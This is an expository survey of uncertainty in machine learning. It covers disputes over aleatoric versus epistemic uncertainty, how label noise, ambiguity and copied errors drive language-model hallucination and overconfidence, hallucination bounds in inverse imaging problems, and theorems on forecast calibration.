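Some researchers define aleatoric uncertainty as the error that the best model of the chosen type would still make with unlimited data, which makes all of this error aleatoric. Others define it as the variation in y at a given x. That variation is zero here, and a learner that could fit curves would make no errors, so under their definition all of the error is epistemic. The trigram model that cannot choose between "her mind" and "his mind" is a similar case.

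Epistemic uncertainty has conflicting definitions too. Suppose a learner knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, and considers the two equally likely. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between the plausible models, it is at its maximum, because one model predicts heads with certainty and the other tails. If it means the number of models that still fit the data, it is close to its minimum, because only two remain out of infinitely many. A third approach measures how far a case is from the training data, so the uncertainty depends on how many similar coins the learner has seen.

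Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the categories become even less clear in a conversation. Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the first Harry Potter film came out but doesn't name a country. The conversation so far leaves several dates possible, which makes the uncertainty aleatoric. But the chatbot can ask which country the user means, which makes the uncertainty epistemic. If the chatbot decides not to ask, the uncertainty is aleatoric again.

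They therefore want researchers to study how chatbots can notice missing details, ask about them and explain in words what remains uncertain. They still consider the two terms useful for conveying a rough intention and for choosing training data, but they ask researchers to define the terms whenever they use them.

### Estimates that rise and fall together

Unclear definitions would matter less if the usual estimates separated the two kinds of uncertainty in practice. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested this on image classifiers in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They applied the entropy decomposition to twelve methods, including ensembles, that produce a range of plausible predictions for each image. They then measured the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

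On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. On CIFAR-10, a smaller collection with ten categories, they were at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods. The two numbers therefore carried almost the same information in most cases.

Some correlation between the two kinds of uncertainty is unavoidable on ImageNet, because ambiguous images are rarer there than clear ones and so the models have less experience with them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found two other measures whose correlation with each other was only 0.15. One, the Mahalanobis method, scores how far an image is from the training images and was the best at detecting artificially corrupted photographs. The other, the uncertainty of an ordinary classifier, followed disagreement among human labellers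 about as well as most methods did.

The Mahalanobis method was trained on corruptions as strong as those in the test, and it lost its advantage on stronger ones. Even so, the low correlation suggests that the decomposition formulas are mainly at fault. The experiment is weaker evidence against the distinction itself, and it did not include language models.

### What the entropy measures capture

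Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, had already given theoretical reasons to distrust the formulas. They accept the mathematics of the decomposition but argue that mutual information, its epistemic term, measures conflict rather than ignorance. A learner that knows nothing about a coin's bias scores only 0.28 bits, while one that has narrowed the possibilities to a two-headed or two-tailed coin scores the maximum of 1 bit, even though it "undoubtedly knows more than nothing".

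Kirchhof and colleagues infer from Wimmer and colleagues' axioms that the second learner's epistemic uncertainty should be close to zero. The axioms do not imply this, and one of them suggests the opposite. It requires that the score never fall when a belief spreads out while its average stays the same. Moving all the probability from the middle of the range to the two ends spreads the belief in this way, so the learner with two possibilities must score at least as high as the one that knows nothing. The score of 1 bit is also easy to interpret, since finding out which coin it is would remove all the uncertainty about the next toss.

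The objection to conditional entropy, the measure of aleatoric uncertainty, is stronger. A learner with no information about a coin's bias also has no information about how random the coin is. Its conditional entropy of 0.72 bits is an average over the possible values, and the coin's true entropy could be anywhere from 0 to 1 bit.

Wimmer and colleagues also question whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. Before a learner has seen any data, an ideal measure would put both total and epistemic uncertainty at their maximum. If both are measured on the same scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves zero aleatoric uncertainty, even if the coin is fair. They conclude that the difference can at best be a lower bound on the true randomness.

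In the experiments, classifiers were trained on between 1% and 100% of the images in two collections. The noise in the images stayed the same, so a good estimate of aleatoric uncertainty should not have been too high when the training set was small. In three of the four combinations of method and collection, the estimate started high and fell as the training set grew, evidently because it included some epistemic uncertainty.

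### Replacing the two categories with a calculation

Bickford Smith and colleagues, in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, trace the confusion to using two words for too many quantities. Researchers use "aleatoric" for the spread of the training data, the spread of the test data, the average entropy in the decomposition, and the entropy that would remain after unlimited data, though these can all differ.

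Their replacement requires the modeller to specify a loss function, a learning method and a policy for collecting new data. The learner's uncertainty is the loss it expects from the best action available to it. With log loss this equals entropy, and with squared error it equals variance. The reducible part is then

current uncertainty − expected uncertainty after unlimited new data under the policy,

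and whatever remains is irreducible under that policy.

For example, a learner may know that a stranger was born on either 3 March or 14 October, with equal probability. If a wrong date counts as a loss of 1 and a right one as a loss of 0, the learner's uncertainty is ½. All of it is irreducible if the learner's policy is to reread the same documents, because the uncertainty stays at ½, but all of it is reducible if the policy is to consult the birth register, which brings it to zero. The result is definite under each policy, and calculating it does not require classifying the birthday as aleatoric or epistemic.

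Nobody can collect unlimited data, so Bickford Smith and colleagues advise estimating how much a limited amount would reduce uncertainty. This helps explain why mutual information remains useful in active learning despite its faults. Active learning adds only a few examples at a time, so the choice of examples should depend on how much the model will learn from the next few. In their experiments, choosing new training examples by mutual information led to better predictions than choosing by total entropy, even though total entropy better estimated the long-run reduction in uncertainty.

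### The case for keeping the distinction

Hüllermeier and Waegeman agree that the two kinds of uncertainty are not absolute, but they still distinguish them within a fixed setting. The modeller must specify the possible inputs, the possible outcomes, the rules the learner can represent and the probability distribution that generates the data. Each input then has definite outcome probabilities, and the uncertainty that remains when those probabilities are known is aleatoric. Uncertainty about which rule is best is epistemic. Each row of the house-price table describes one such setting, and its figures are unambiguous.

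This definition fits awkwardly with models that are too simple. If the set of rules is fixed, no amount of data removes the error of fitting a straight line to a curve. Hüllermeier and Waegeman still call this uncertainty epistemic, because a richer set of rules would remove it. "Reducible" must therefore cover changes to the model as well as new data.

Engineers also still use both terms. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li gives the example of wind pressing on a building. The wind is random, and the engineers' description of that randomness is also uncertain because it is based on limited records.

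Heiss and colleagues give practical evidence for treating the two kinds of uncertainty separately, though they call the distinction a theoretical abstraction. They compare an ensemble of classifiers to a group of doctors. If every doctor is too unsure to make a diagnosis, the uncertainty is aleatoric, and if the doctors give confident but contradictory diagnoses, it is epistemic. Averaging their opinions can give the same probabilities in both cases.

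Their method adjusts the ensemble with two constants. One controls how confident each classifier is, and the other controls how much the classifiers disagree. On text-classification tasks, the method lowered log loss by up to 15% compared with leading calibration methods. An ensemble of five classifiers could outperform ensembles of up to 50 that used a single constant for total uncertainty. The improvement shows that adjusting two parts of the uncertainty separately is more useful than adjusting the total, whether or not the parts match the true amounts of randomness and ignorance.

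### A birthday missing from the training text

A missing birthday is a borderline case because the uncertainty clearly comes from ignorance, yet the training text cannot remove it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) describes a general version of this problem, in which a learner needs to know which of two equally likely possibilities is true but its training data carry no information about the answer. The mutual information stays at 1 bit however many examples the learner collects, although a single observation from another source would reveal which possibility is true.

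The paper therefore distinguishes being ignorant of something from being able to reduce that ignorance. It divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more samples from the same source would remove and a part that only a different source would remove. Uncertainty about a birthday missing from one sample of documents may belong to the first part, because a larger sample might include it. If no document of the usual kind mentions the birthday, the uncertainty belongs to the second part.

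For a stranger with two equally likely birthdays and a coin that the learner knows to be fair, the remaining uncertainty depends on what the learner can consult:

| What the learner can consult | Stranger's birthday | Next toss of the coin |
|---|---|---|
| The original training text only | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| More text from the same source | 0 if a document gives the date, otherwise 1 bit | 1 bit |
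| An accurate birth register | 0 | 1 bit |
| Precise measurements of the coin in the air | 1 bit | Less than 1 bit |

In the first row, the birthday and the coin toss are equally unpredictable, and Kalai and colleagues' bound for birthdays relies on this. The lowest possible error rate also depends on the setting. The Bayes error for a birthday is zero, but a rule that has only the training text and must name a date will almost always be wrong.

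Whether hallucination is unavoidable therefore also depends on what stays fixed. Kalai and Vempala's bound holds for a calibrated model that learns only from its training documents. The proof doesn't use the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic", so disputes about their definitions don't weaken it. But the bound doesn't cover a system that can search a birth register, because such a system doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

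Kirchhof and colleagues miss this consequence of their own argument. They cite theorems on hallucination as evidence that wrong outputs from language models and chatbots "can never be fully prevented", but they also stress that a chatbot can retrieve missing information and ask the user questions. The diagonal argument still applies to such a chatbot if it must answer every possible question. But for a fact such as a birthday, retrieving the information or asking the user can remove the ignorance that made an error likely, unless the search fails or the source is wrong.

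## Whether noise, conflict and ambiguity in the data force confident errors

Most of the hallucination theorems described so far assume error-free training data. Real text contains mistakes and contradictions, reports random events and includes questions that people interpret differently. All of these can make a system wrong, but they don't necessarily make it overconfident.

### Naming, sampling and reporting the odds

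Suppose a bent coin lands heads with probability 0.7, and a learner has seen so many tosses that it knows this probability exactly. When asked how the next toss will land, the learner can name the more likely side, pick a side at random with a 70% chance of choosing heads, or report the probability.

| Answer | Share of false answers | Confidence the answer deserves |
|---|---|---|
| Always "heads" | 30% | 70% |
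| "Heads" 70% of the time, "tails" 30% of the time | 42% | 70% for "heads", 30% for "tails" |
| "Heads has a 70% chance" | 0% | Near certainty |

The 30% in the first row is the Bayes error. The 42% in the second row is the chance that the answer and the coin disagree, 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7. In general, sampling is wrong with probability 1 − Σp², where the sum runs over the probabilities of all the outcomes. This is always between one and two times the Bayes error.

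A program that samples text from a language model behaves as the second row describes. Even if the model's probabilities are exactly right, the program makes extra errors because sampling is a poor way to predict a series of tosses, though it is the correct way to simulate one.

Randomness therefore forces errors from a system that must name one outcome, but it doesn't force overconfidence. A system that answers "heads, with 70% confidence" is wrong 30% of the time, as its stated confidence implies. If it answers only "heads", that 30% are confident errors. Adding the odds would remove the overconfidence, though the system would be wrong just as often.

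The third row assumes that the learner knows the odds. An estimate based on only a few tosses would add some epistemic error.

### Repeated copies of a fact

A mistaken document differs from a coin toss because there is a fact that it gets wrong. Suppose a person was born on one of two equally likely dates, and each document independently gives the wrong one with probability 0.3. A learner that picks the date given by most documents will be right more often as the number of documents grows.

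| Documents | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 15 | 5% |

Noise leaves the learner more ignorant after the same amount of data. Before reading anything, the learner is missing 1 bit of information about the date. A reliable first document would supply the whole bit and settle the date, while a first document with a 30% error rate supplies only 0.12 bits on average. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, that a noisy label never gives more information about the process behind the data than a clean one does.

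The learner can still work out how sure to be. Each extra document supporting one date over the other multiplies the odds in that date's favour by 7/3. With five documents, a 3–2 split warrants 70% confidence, a 4–1 split 93% and a 5–0 split almost 99%. Weighted by how often each split occurs, the average confidence is 84%, which is exactly how often the majority is right. A learner that knows the error rate is therefore perfectly calibrated, even though about a third of its data may be wrong.

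A base model matches the frequencies in its text rather than taking a majority vote, so it should give the right date a probability of 0.7 and the wrong date 0.3, however many documents it was trained on. Sampling from these probabilities will produce the wrong date 30% of the time, even after a million documents that together leave no real doubt about the birthday. Kalai and colleagues list this copying of errors among the causes of false outputs, under the name "garbage in, garbage out", but they don't analyse it formally. Repetition helps only if something turns the frequencies into a judgement about the truth. In this example, always choosing the most probable date would be enough.

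A learner cannot use repetition to check a fact that appears only once. Such a fact counts as known in the bound for error-free data, but if 30% of documents are wrong, the learner should be only 70% sure of it.

### Learning a rule from mistaken labels

When facts follow a rule, a learner can use examples of some cases to correct errors in others. Angluin and Laird (1988) analysed this situation in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, using the illustration of a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching luggage. Some searches miss hidden goods, and others incriminate an innocent traveller, so each label ("smuggler" or "not a smuggler") is wrong with some probability η, independently of the other labels.

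Their method is to choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Suppose a candidate rule is wrong about a share d of travellers. It disagrees with a label either when the rule is wrong and the label right, or when the rule is right and the label wrong. The probability of a disagreement is

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

The true rule has d = 0, so it disagrees with a share η of the labels. A worse rule disagrees more often, by d(1 − 2η), and with enough examples this gap becomes visible. If there are N candidate rules, and the official wants an error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the proof shows that it is enough to have

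m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

examples. Angluin and Laird's official wants a rule that is right about 80% of travellers, and wants to be 98% sure of finding one. With 1,000 candidate rules, the formula gives these numbers:

| Share of wrong labels | Sufficient number of examples |
|---|---|
| 0% | 580 |
| 10% | 900 |
| 30% | 3,600 |
| 45% | 57,600 |
| 50% | No number is enough |

(An official who knew that every label was right could use a simpler method that needs only 55 examples.) In the fourth row, the official's final rule is wrong about at most 20% of travellers, although 45% of the training labels were wrong. With more examples, the official could reduce the 20% as far as they liked. A learner can therefore become much more accurate than its teacher, even without knowing η in advance, as long as η is below one half.

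The result has two limits even when its assumptions hold. Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can take an impractical amount of computation, though Angluin and Laird give an efficient method for one important class of rules. The result also helps little with arbitrary facts. If each person's birthday is one of two dates and no pattern connects the birthdays, every additional person doubles the number of candidate rules. The number of examples the formula requires then grows in proportion to the number of people, because each birthday has to appear repeatedly in the data.

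### Errors that documents share

These results depend mainly on the errors being independent. Angluin and Laird contrast their random errors with errors that an adversary chooses. Kearns and Li had shown in 1987 that, for a very wide range of rules, no learner can reliably get its error rate down to ε if the adversary controls a share ε or more of the examples. An official who wants to classify 80% of travellers correctly can therefore cope with random mistakes in 45% of the labels, but not with an adversary who controls 20% of the examples.

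Documents can share a mistake without anyone intending it, because writers copy from one another. Suppose 15 documents all take a birthday from one register, which is wrong with probability 0.3. The documents all agree, so the majority is wrong 30% of the time, compared with 5% if their errors were independent. A learner that assumed independence would multiply the odds by 7/3 fifteen times and put its chance of being wrong at about one in 330,000. This severe overconfidence results from a false assumption about how the errors arose. A learner that accounted for the copying would be only 70% confident in the birthday.

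A popular falsehood is harder to deal with because most documents repeat it, so more text makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer. Angluin and Laird note that when more than half of the labels are wrong, they are equally good evidence for the opposite rule with a lower error rate. The labels alone don't show which rule is correct, so the learner needs other evidence, such as a trusted source or facts that contradict the popular belief. Without it, the learner can still avoid a false claim by saying "most sources give 3 March", which is true whatever the actual birthday is.

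Kalai and colleagues cite three studies, from 2021 to 2025, as evidence that language models replicate errors from their training data. One introduced TruthfulQA, an early benchmark built around popular misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues add that post-training reduces some such errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared scattered label errors with shared ones. They trained a small model to read a message and choose among named options, such as the department that should handle a complaint. They corrupted the labels of its 2,818 training examples in two ways. Scattered errors could be any of the wrong options, while shared errors were always the option that the model most easily confused with the right one, so the wrong labels agreed with each other.

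| Corruption of the training labels | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10%, scattered | −0.2 (too small to detect) |
| 20%, scattered | −3.4 |
| 40%, scattered | −8.7 |
| 20%, shared | −7.4 |

Accuracy without added errors was 86.9%. At the same 20% rate, shared errors reduced accuracy by more than twice as much as scattered ones. The study is small, with synthetic messages and one run for each kind of corruption. Khan and Misri also used the test questions to find the most confusable options, which may have exaggerated the difference.

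Text that appears often can mislead a model even when it is true. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking even though the car has to be there, perhaps because text so often connects short distances with walking. On 500 everyday questions of this type, the error rates were 3.6% for a Gemini model, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek.

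In another test, models had to decide which of two similar scientists matched a description whose last sentence ruled one of them out. When the choice was between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, for instance, that sentence said the physicist did not formulate special relativity. On 2,925 questions, eight model configurations without web access had error rates from 2.5% to 37.2%. Many errors remained even when the model could correctly answer separate questions about the relevant facts, so missing knowledge doesn't explain those errors. The evidence that word frequencies are responsible is weaker. Hu and colleagues prove that a more frequent association can determine the model's answer, but they assume that the question itself doesn't shift the balance between the two candidates.

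### Ambiguous questions and disagreeing labellers

Suppose 70% of the people who ask for the capital of Georgia mean the country. A system that always answers "Tbilisi" gives 30% of them the wrong city, the same error rate as for the bent coin. Here, though, the system can do better than report odds by giving both capitals or asking which Georgia the user means.

Kalai and colleagues leave ambiguity of this kind outside their theorems. In their example, a user asks about phones and the model answers about mobile phones, but the user meant landlines. Their definition of an error uses only the question and the answer, and nobody can detect the misunderstanding from those alone. They suggest extending the theory with a "hidden context" that the judge sees but the model doesn't, and they link this to aleatoric uncertainty. The link is apt for a system that can't ask the user what they meant,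 because people mean different things by the same words.

People who label training data may disagree because some make mistakes or because their judgements really differ. If two in five readers find a joke offensive and three don't, there may be no single correct label. A system that predicts a randomly chosen reader's verdict will be wrong at least 40% of the time, but it could accurately report that readers split 60–40.

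In Khan and Misri's data, errors concentrate on contested cases, although the labellers were language models rather than people. A second model's label differed from the official one on 3.5% of the test questions. The trained model's answer differed from the official label on 39.9% of those questions and on 12.2% of the others. Some of the contested labels may be wrong, so the trained model's "errors" could include right answers.

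Ambiguity also makes mistakes in labelling more harmful, as Feng and colleagues point out. Suppose careful judges would call a blurred photograph a cat 55% of the time and a dog 45% of the time. Careless labelling then turns 20% of the "cat" labels into "dog" and 5% of the "dog" labels into "cat". The share of "cat" labels falls to

0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.05 = 46%,

so "dog" becomes the likelier label, and further data of the same quality will only confirm it. For a clear photograph of a cat, the same carelessness leaves 80% of the labels correct, and the majority is still right. A learner that reports its probabilities for the blurred photograph will be off by less than nine percentage points, whereas one that names the likelier animal switches to the wrong one.

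### Several true signals behind one measurement

Work on medical and satellite imaging describes ambiguity more exactly. An MRI scanner can save time by taking fewer readings, but then several different images may fit those readings, and a neural network has to supply the missing detail. Recovering a signal from an indirect measurement is called an inverse problem. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, May 2026) examines how large the false details in such images have to be.

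They build on a theorem from *On the existence of optimal set-valued decoders and their accuracy bounds* (Gottschling, Campodonico and colleagues, 2023). The feasible set of a measurement contains every signal that could have produced it, allowing for noise, and its diameter is the greatest distance between two of those signals. For any reconstruction method, the worst-case error is at least half this diameter.

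The proof needs only two signals, x and x′, that fit the same measurement and lie a distance D apart. The method receives the same measurement in both cases, so it returns the same answer z. The direct route from x to x′ can't be longer than a detour through z:

D ≤ |x − z| + |z − x′|.

At least one of the distances on the right must therefore be D/2 or more.

Suppose a sensor records only the average brightness of two pixels, and it reads 5. Each pixel is either black (0) or white (10), so the true image is (0, 10) or (10, 0). If distance means the largest difference in any pixel, the set of possible images has a diameter of 10. A method that returns two grey pixels, (5, 5), is off by 5 whichever image is true, and no method can guarantee a smaller error. If it returns (0, 10) instead, it is either exactly right or off by 10.

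The grey answer contains an error but doesn't look like a real image, since real pixels are black or white in this example. Iagaru and colleagues define a hallucination as a false detail that looks realistic. They prove that a method must hallucinate for some true signal if it meets three conditions:

- Its answers are realistic.
- Its answers fit the measurement.
- If it returns several answers, they all lie close together, within less than half the diameter of the feasible set.

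A method that returns a single image always meets the third condition. The theorem shows that hallucination is unavoidable for a system that must produce one realistic image consistent with an ambiguous measurement, regardless of how the system works or how much data it was trained on.

This theorem doesn't apply to a method that reports the whole feasible set. A method that returns both (0, 10) and (10, 0) violates the third condition, and it correctly reports that one of them is the true image. The half-diameter bound still applies, because Gottschling and colleagues score a set of answers by the member farthest from the truth. On that score, the pair has an error of 10 and does worse than the grey image. The score makes sense if a doctor might act on any image in the set, but it is the wrong one if the doctor treats the images as alternatives and orders another scan.

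The experiments include both responses to ambiguity. Iagaru and colleagues added a cyst to a brain scan in a way that barely changed the readings from a scanner running eight times faster than normal. A standard reconstruction network returned nearly the same image with and without the cyst, so it would have missed a similar real cyst. In a test that sharpened satellite images fourfold, errors on small patches fell to about half the diameter of the feasible set, the set of images consistent with the input. This suggests that the network returned something near the middle of that set, which made the image less sharp.

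Noise in the measurements makes the problem worse because it enlarges the feasible set. When Iagaru and colleagues trained networks to sharpen handwritten digits, the network trained without noise produced no hallucinations on 100 test images, and the number of hallucinations rose with the noise level. More or better measurements would shrink the feasible set, just as a follow-up question removes the ambiguity about Georgia.

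### Networks that memorise wrong labels

A large network can memorize its training labels, including the wrong ones. Feng and colleagues compare two extremes to work out how this affects confidence. Suppose every photograph has one clear subject, and 30% of the labels are wrong at random.

| What the network does | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learns the label frequencies from unlimited data | 70% | 100% |
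| Memorises one label for each photograph | 100% | 70% |

In the first case, the network always ranks the right label highest but gives it a probability of only 70%, because 30% of the labels are wrong. It is therefore underconfident about the truth. In the second, log loss keeps falling until the network gives every memorised label a probability of 1, which makes it overconfident by exactly its error rate. The second case is idealised, because it assumes that the training set contains every possible photograph once, but it shows that the overconfidence comes from combining a single noisy label per photograph with a network that fits those labels perfectly.

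Knowing the error rate doesn't prevent this. Feng and colleagues corrected the loss using the true probability of each kind of labelling mistake. Test accuracy rose at first, but with prolonged training it fell back to the level of uncorrected networks. The correction improved accuracy and calibration when they trained only a simple final layer on a pretrained network, which leaves less room for memorising. Using ten labels per image instead of one also raised the accuracy of the corrected networks, as expected from the calculation with repeated copies.

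Memorising wrong labels doesn't necessarily stop a network from learning the right rule. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained small networks to add numbers on a "clock" with 113 positions, after replacing up to 80% of the training answers with random wrong ones. At the highest noise levels, the networks were much less accurate on new sums. But when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest repeating pattern in each neuron's connections, the reduced network answered new sums almost perfectly. The full network had learned how to add, but the memorised mistakes interfered with its answers. Networks too small to memorise the mistakes often gave the true answer even for mislabelled examples, with a lower probability that reflected the share of correct labels.

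Language models that receive further training on wrong labels lose accuracy in an uneven way. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tested three older models on judging whether reviews were positive or negative:

| Model | No wrong labels | 20% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion parameters) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) | 94.1% | 91.6% | 85.1% |

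Typing errors in 40% of the reviews changed these scores by less than half a percentage point, so the typos did far less harm in this task than wrong answers did. The experiment measured accuracy but not confidence.

Khan and Misri did measure confidence, and their result runs against the expectation that noise makes models overconfident. Their model was overconfident when they trained it on clean labels and underconfident in every run with corrupted ones. A likely contributor is the last step of training, which adjusts the model's confidence to match its accuracy on a set of held-back examples. In the noisy runs, those examples contained wrong labels too. If a model choosing between two options is right 90% of the time and 20% of the held-back labels are wrong, it will appear to be right only

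0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

of the time, and the adjustment will lower its confidence accordingly. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) likewise found that calibration methods are more sensitive to wrong labels than the training of the network itself. A modest set of carefully checked labels may therefore do more for a model's calibration than for its accuracy.

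## When perfect calibration or zero error can be achieved

Random mistakes in the data can prevent a learner from always being right, but the learner can still be calibrated. Zero error is possible only if the input determines the outcome and the learner can find the rule that connects them. Calibration requires much less, and in some settings a forecaster can guarantee it without knowing anything about what it is forecasting.

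### Zero error

No amount of data would let a system predict every coin toss correctly. A person's birthday has a Bayes error of zero, so the only obstacle is learning it. The amount of data needed depends on how many possibilities the learner has to rule out.

Suppose a learner has a list of N candidate rules, one of which is always right, and its examples contain no mistakes. It can discard every rule that disagrees with an example and choose any rule that is left. A rule that is wrong in more than a share ε of cases agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ. There are fewer than N such rules, so the chance that any of them survives is below N(1 − ε)ᵐ. To push this chance below δ, it is enough to have

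m = ln(N/δ) / ε

examples. For the customs official with 1,000 candidate rules, who wants to be 98% sure of a rule that is right about 80% of travellers, this gives the 55 error-free examples mentioned earlier. Doubling the number of rules adds only three or four examples, while halving the permitted error doubles the number needed.

The formula gives a low error rate, but zero error is also possible when the list is finite. If every wrong rule on the official's list fails for at least 1% of travellers, 1,082 examples are enough to leave only the true rule, again with 98% probability.

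Without such a list, no learner is guaranteed a low error rate. Suppose there are 2,000 people, each born on one of two dates, and a learner reads 1,000 documents, each giving the birthday of a person picked at random. Some people come up more than once, so about 1,213 never come up at all. If each date were set by a fair coin flip, any learner would be wrong about half of those people on average, or 30% of the whole group. That figure is an average over all possible sets of birthdays, so for every learner there is at least one set on which its expected error is 30% or more, even though answering from a complete list of the birthdays would produce no errors. This is a version of the no-free-lunch theorem. A better algorithm does not remove this limit, so the learner needs either more documents or a reason to expect some sets of birthdays over others.

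### Calibration from the base rate

A forecaster can be calibrated by always forecasting the base rate, the overall frequency of an event, though this gives the user little information. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, separates such a forecaster from a better one. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every second day. If rain counts as 1 and a dry day as 0, a forecaster who is right every time scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

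A forecaster who doesn't know the base rate can learn it. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considers someone who has seen r rainy days out of n and forecasts rain with probability (r + 1)/(n + 2). If the frequency of rain converges, these forecasts converge to the same value and are calibrated in the long run.

These forecasts can still be miscalibrated on a chosen subset of days. Suppose it rains on 80% of the days that follow a wet day and on 20% of those that follow a dry one. It then rains on half of all days, and the forecasts approach 50%. On days that follow a wet day, the forecasts are therefore near 50%, but it rains 80% of the time.

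### Forecasters who expect to be calibrated

Dawid's main theorem describes what forecasters must believe about their own calibration if they are coherent Bayesians. A coherent Bayesian's probabilities for all future events obey the laws of probability and are updated as evidence comes in. Coherence is a mild requirement. In a comment published with the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane pointed out that someone can be coherent and still be sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one.

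A coherent forecaster is certain that the average forecast and the frequency of rain will converge over any infinite set of days, as long as the decision to include each day uses only what the forecaster knows the day before. The set might contain every day with a forecast near 30%, or every day after rain.

The proof treats the gap between outcome and forecast like the winnings from a fair bet. On a day with a 30% forecast, the gap is 0.7 if it rains and −0.3 if it doesn't. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the expected gap is

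0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.

Each gap has a variance of at most 1/4, and the gaps on different days are uncorrelated. The average of n gaps therefore has a typical size of at most 1/(2√n), like the error in estimating a fair coin's chance of heads from n tosses.

The forecaster's own probabilities may have little to do with the actual weather. Dawid describes a case in which the forecasts do become calibrated, because the forecaster's range of models includes the true one and the data are eventually enough to identify it. Outside such cases, a forecaster can be badly miscalibrated and still be certain of long-run success.

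Dawid thought this result damaged the theory of coherence. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature they think the next day's maximum has an even chance of exceeding, and over many years 80% of the maximums exceed it. The sensible response is to name higher temperatures, but a coherent forecaster cannot do so, because each forecast already takes the whole record into account. Dawid concluded that forecasters should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as those from a computer program and replace them if they fail, even though replacing them is incoherent.

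### Weather that defeats every fixed rule

Dawid thought it possible but doubtful that a coherent forecaster could be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985) ruled it out in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. If the chance of rain depends on the forecast through a function whose output never equals its input, no forecast can match the frequency that follows it. For example, the function could add 50 percentage points to any forecast of up to 50% and subtract any higher forecast from 100%. Rain would then be 80% likely after a forecast of 30%, and 30% likely after a forecast of 70%.

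An even simpler adversary makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below one half. Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, credits the argument to Oakes and to Dawid's published reply. Against the forecaster who uses (r + 1)/(n + 2), it works like this:

| Day | Forecast | Weather |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Dry |
| 2 | 33.3% | Rain |
| 3 | 50% | Dry |
| 4 | 40% | Rain |
| 5 | 50% | Dry |
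| 6 | 42.9% | Rain |

The pattern continues forever, so it never rains after a forecast of 50% and always rains after a lower one. Every deterministic rule does as badly, because its forecasts of 50% or more are always at least 50 percentage points too high and its lower forecasts are always more than 50 points too low.

Belot proves that, for any forecasting rule, the sequences that defeat it are "typical" in a topological sense. If two players take turns extending a record of wet and dry days, each adding as many days as they like, and one wants the forecaster to end up calibrated, the other can always prevent it by following the adversary's rule for long enough at every turn. A Bayesian forecaster still gives all the sequences that defeat them a combined probability of zero, so typical sequences in this sense need not be probable. Ordinary weather also doesn't react to forecasts. The result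 is a strong objection to certainty about one's own calibration, but it doesn't show that real forecasters usually fail.

### Randomised forecasts

An adversary who chooses the weather can prevent calibration only by knowing each day's forecast first. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who chooses partly at random can get arbitrarily close to calibration on every sequence, even if the adversary knows the forecaster's method and all past forecasts, but not how that day's random choice will turn out. Hart writes in *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022) that several journals rejected the paper without review because the result "cannot be true", and that it appeared seven years after the technical report.

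Hart found a short proof in 1995 that treats forecasting as a T-day game between a forecaster and a "rainmaker". The forecaster may use only N evenly spaced forecasts, such as 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% when N is 10.

1. Suppose first that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, and with it each day's chance of rain. The nearest permitted forecast is off by at most 1/(2N).
2. Luck adds a gap between the chance of rain and its frequency. Because N forecasts share T days, the expected size of this gap is at most ½√(N/T).
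3. With T = N³ days, the second error is also at most 1/(2N), so the expected total is at most 1/N.
4. The forecaster thus has a good reply to each strategy the rainmaker could use. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem for finite games, there must then be a single randomised strategy that does equally well against all of them.

With ten permitted forecasts, 1,000 days are enough to guarantee an expected error of at most 10 percentage points. Guaranteeing at most 1 point takes 100 permitted forecasts and a million days. Hart's proof doesn't construct the strategy, though other proofs do. The spacing between permitted forecasts must also keep shrinking for the error to vanish. Vyugin (2008) showed that at any fixed level of precision, a version of Oakes's example defeats randomised forecasts too.

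A guarantee that holds for any weather makes calibration a poor test of expertise, because a forecaster can pass it without knowing any meteorology.

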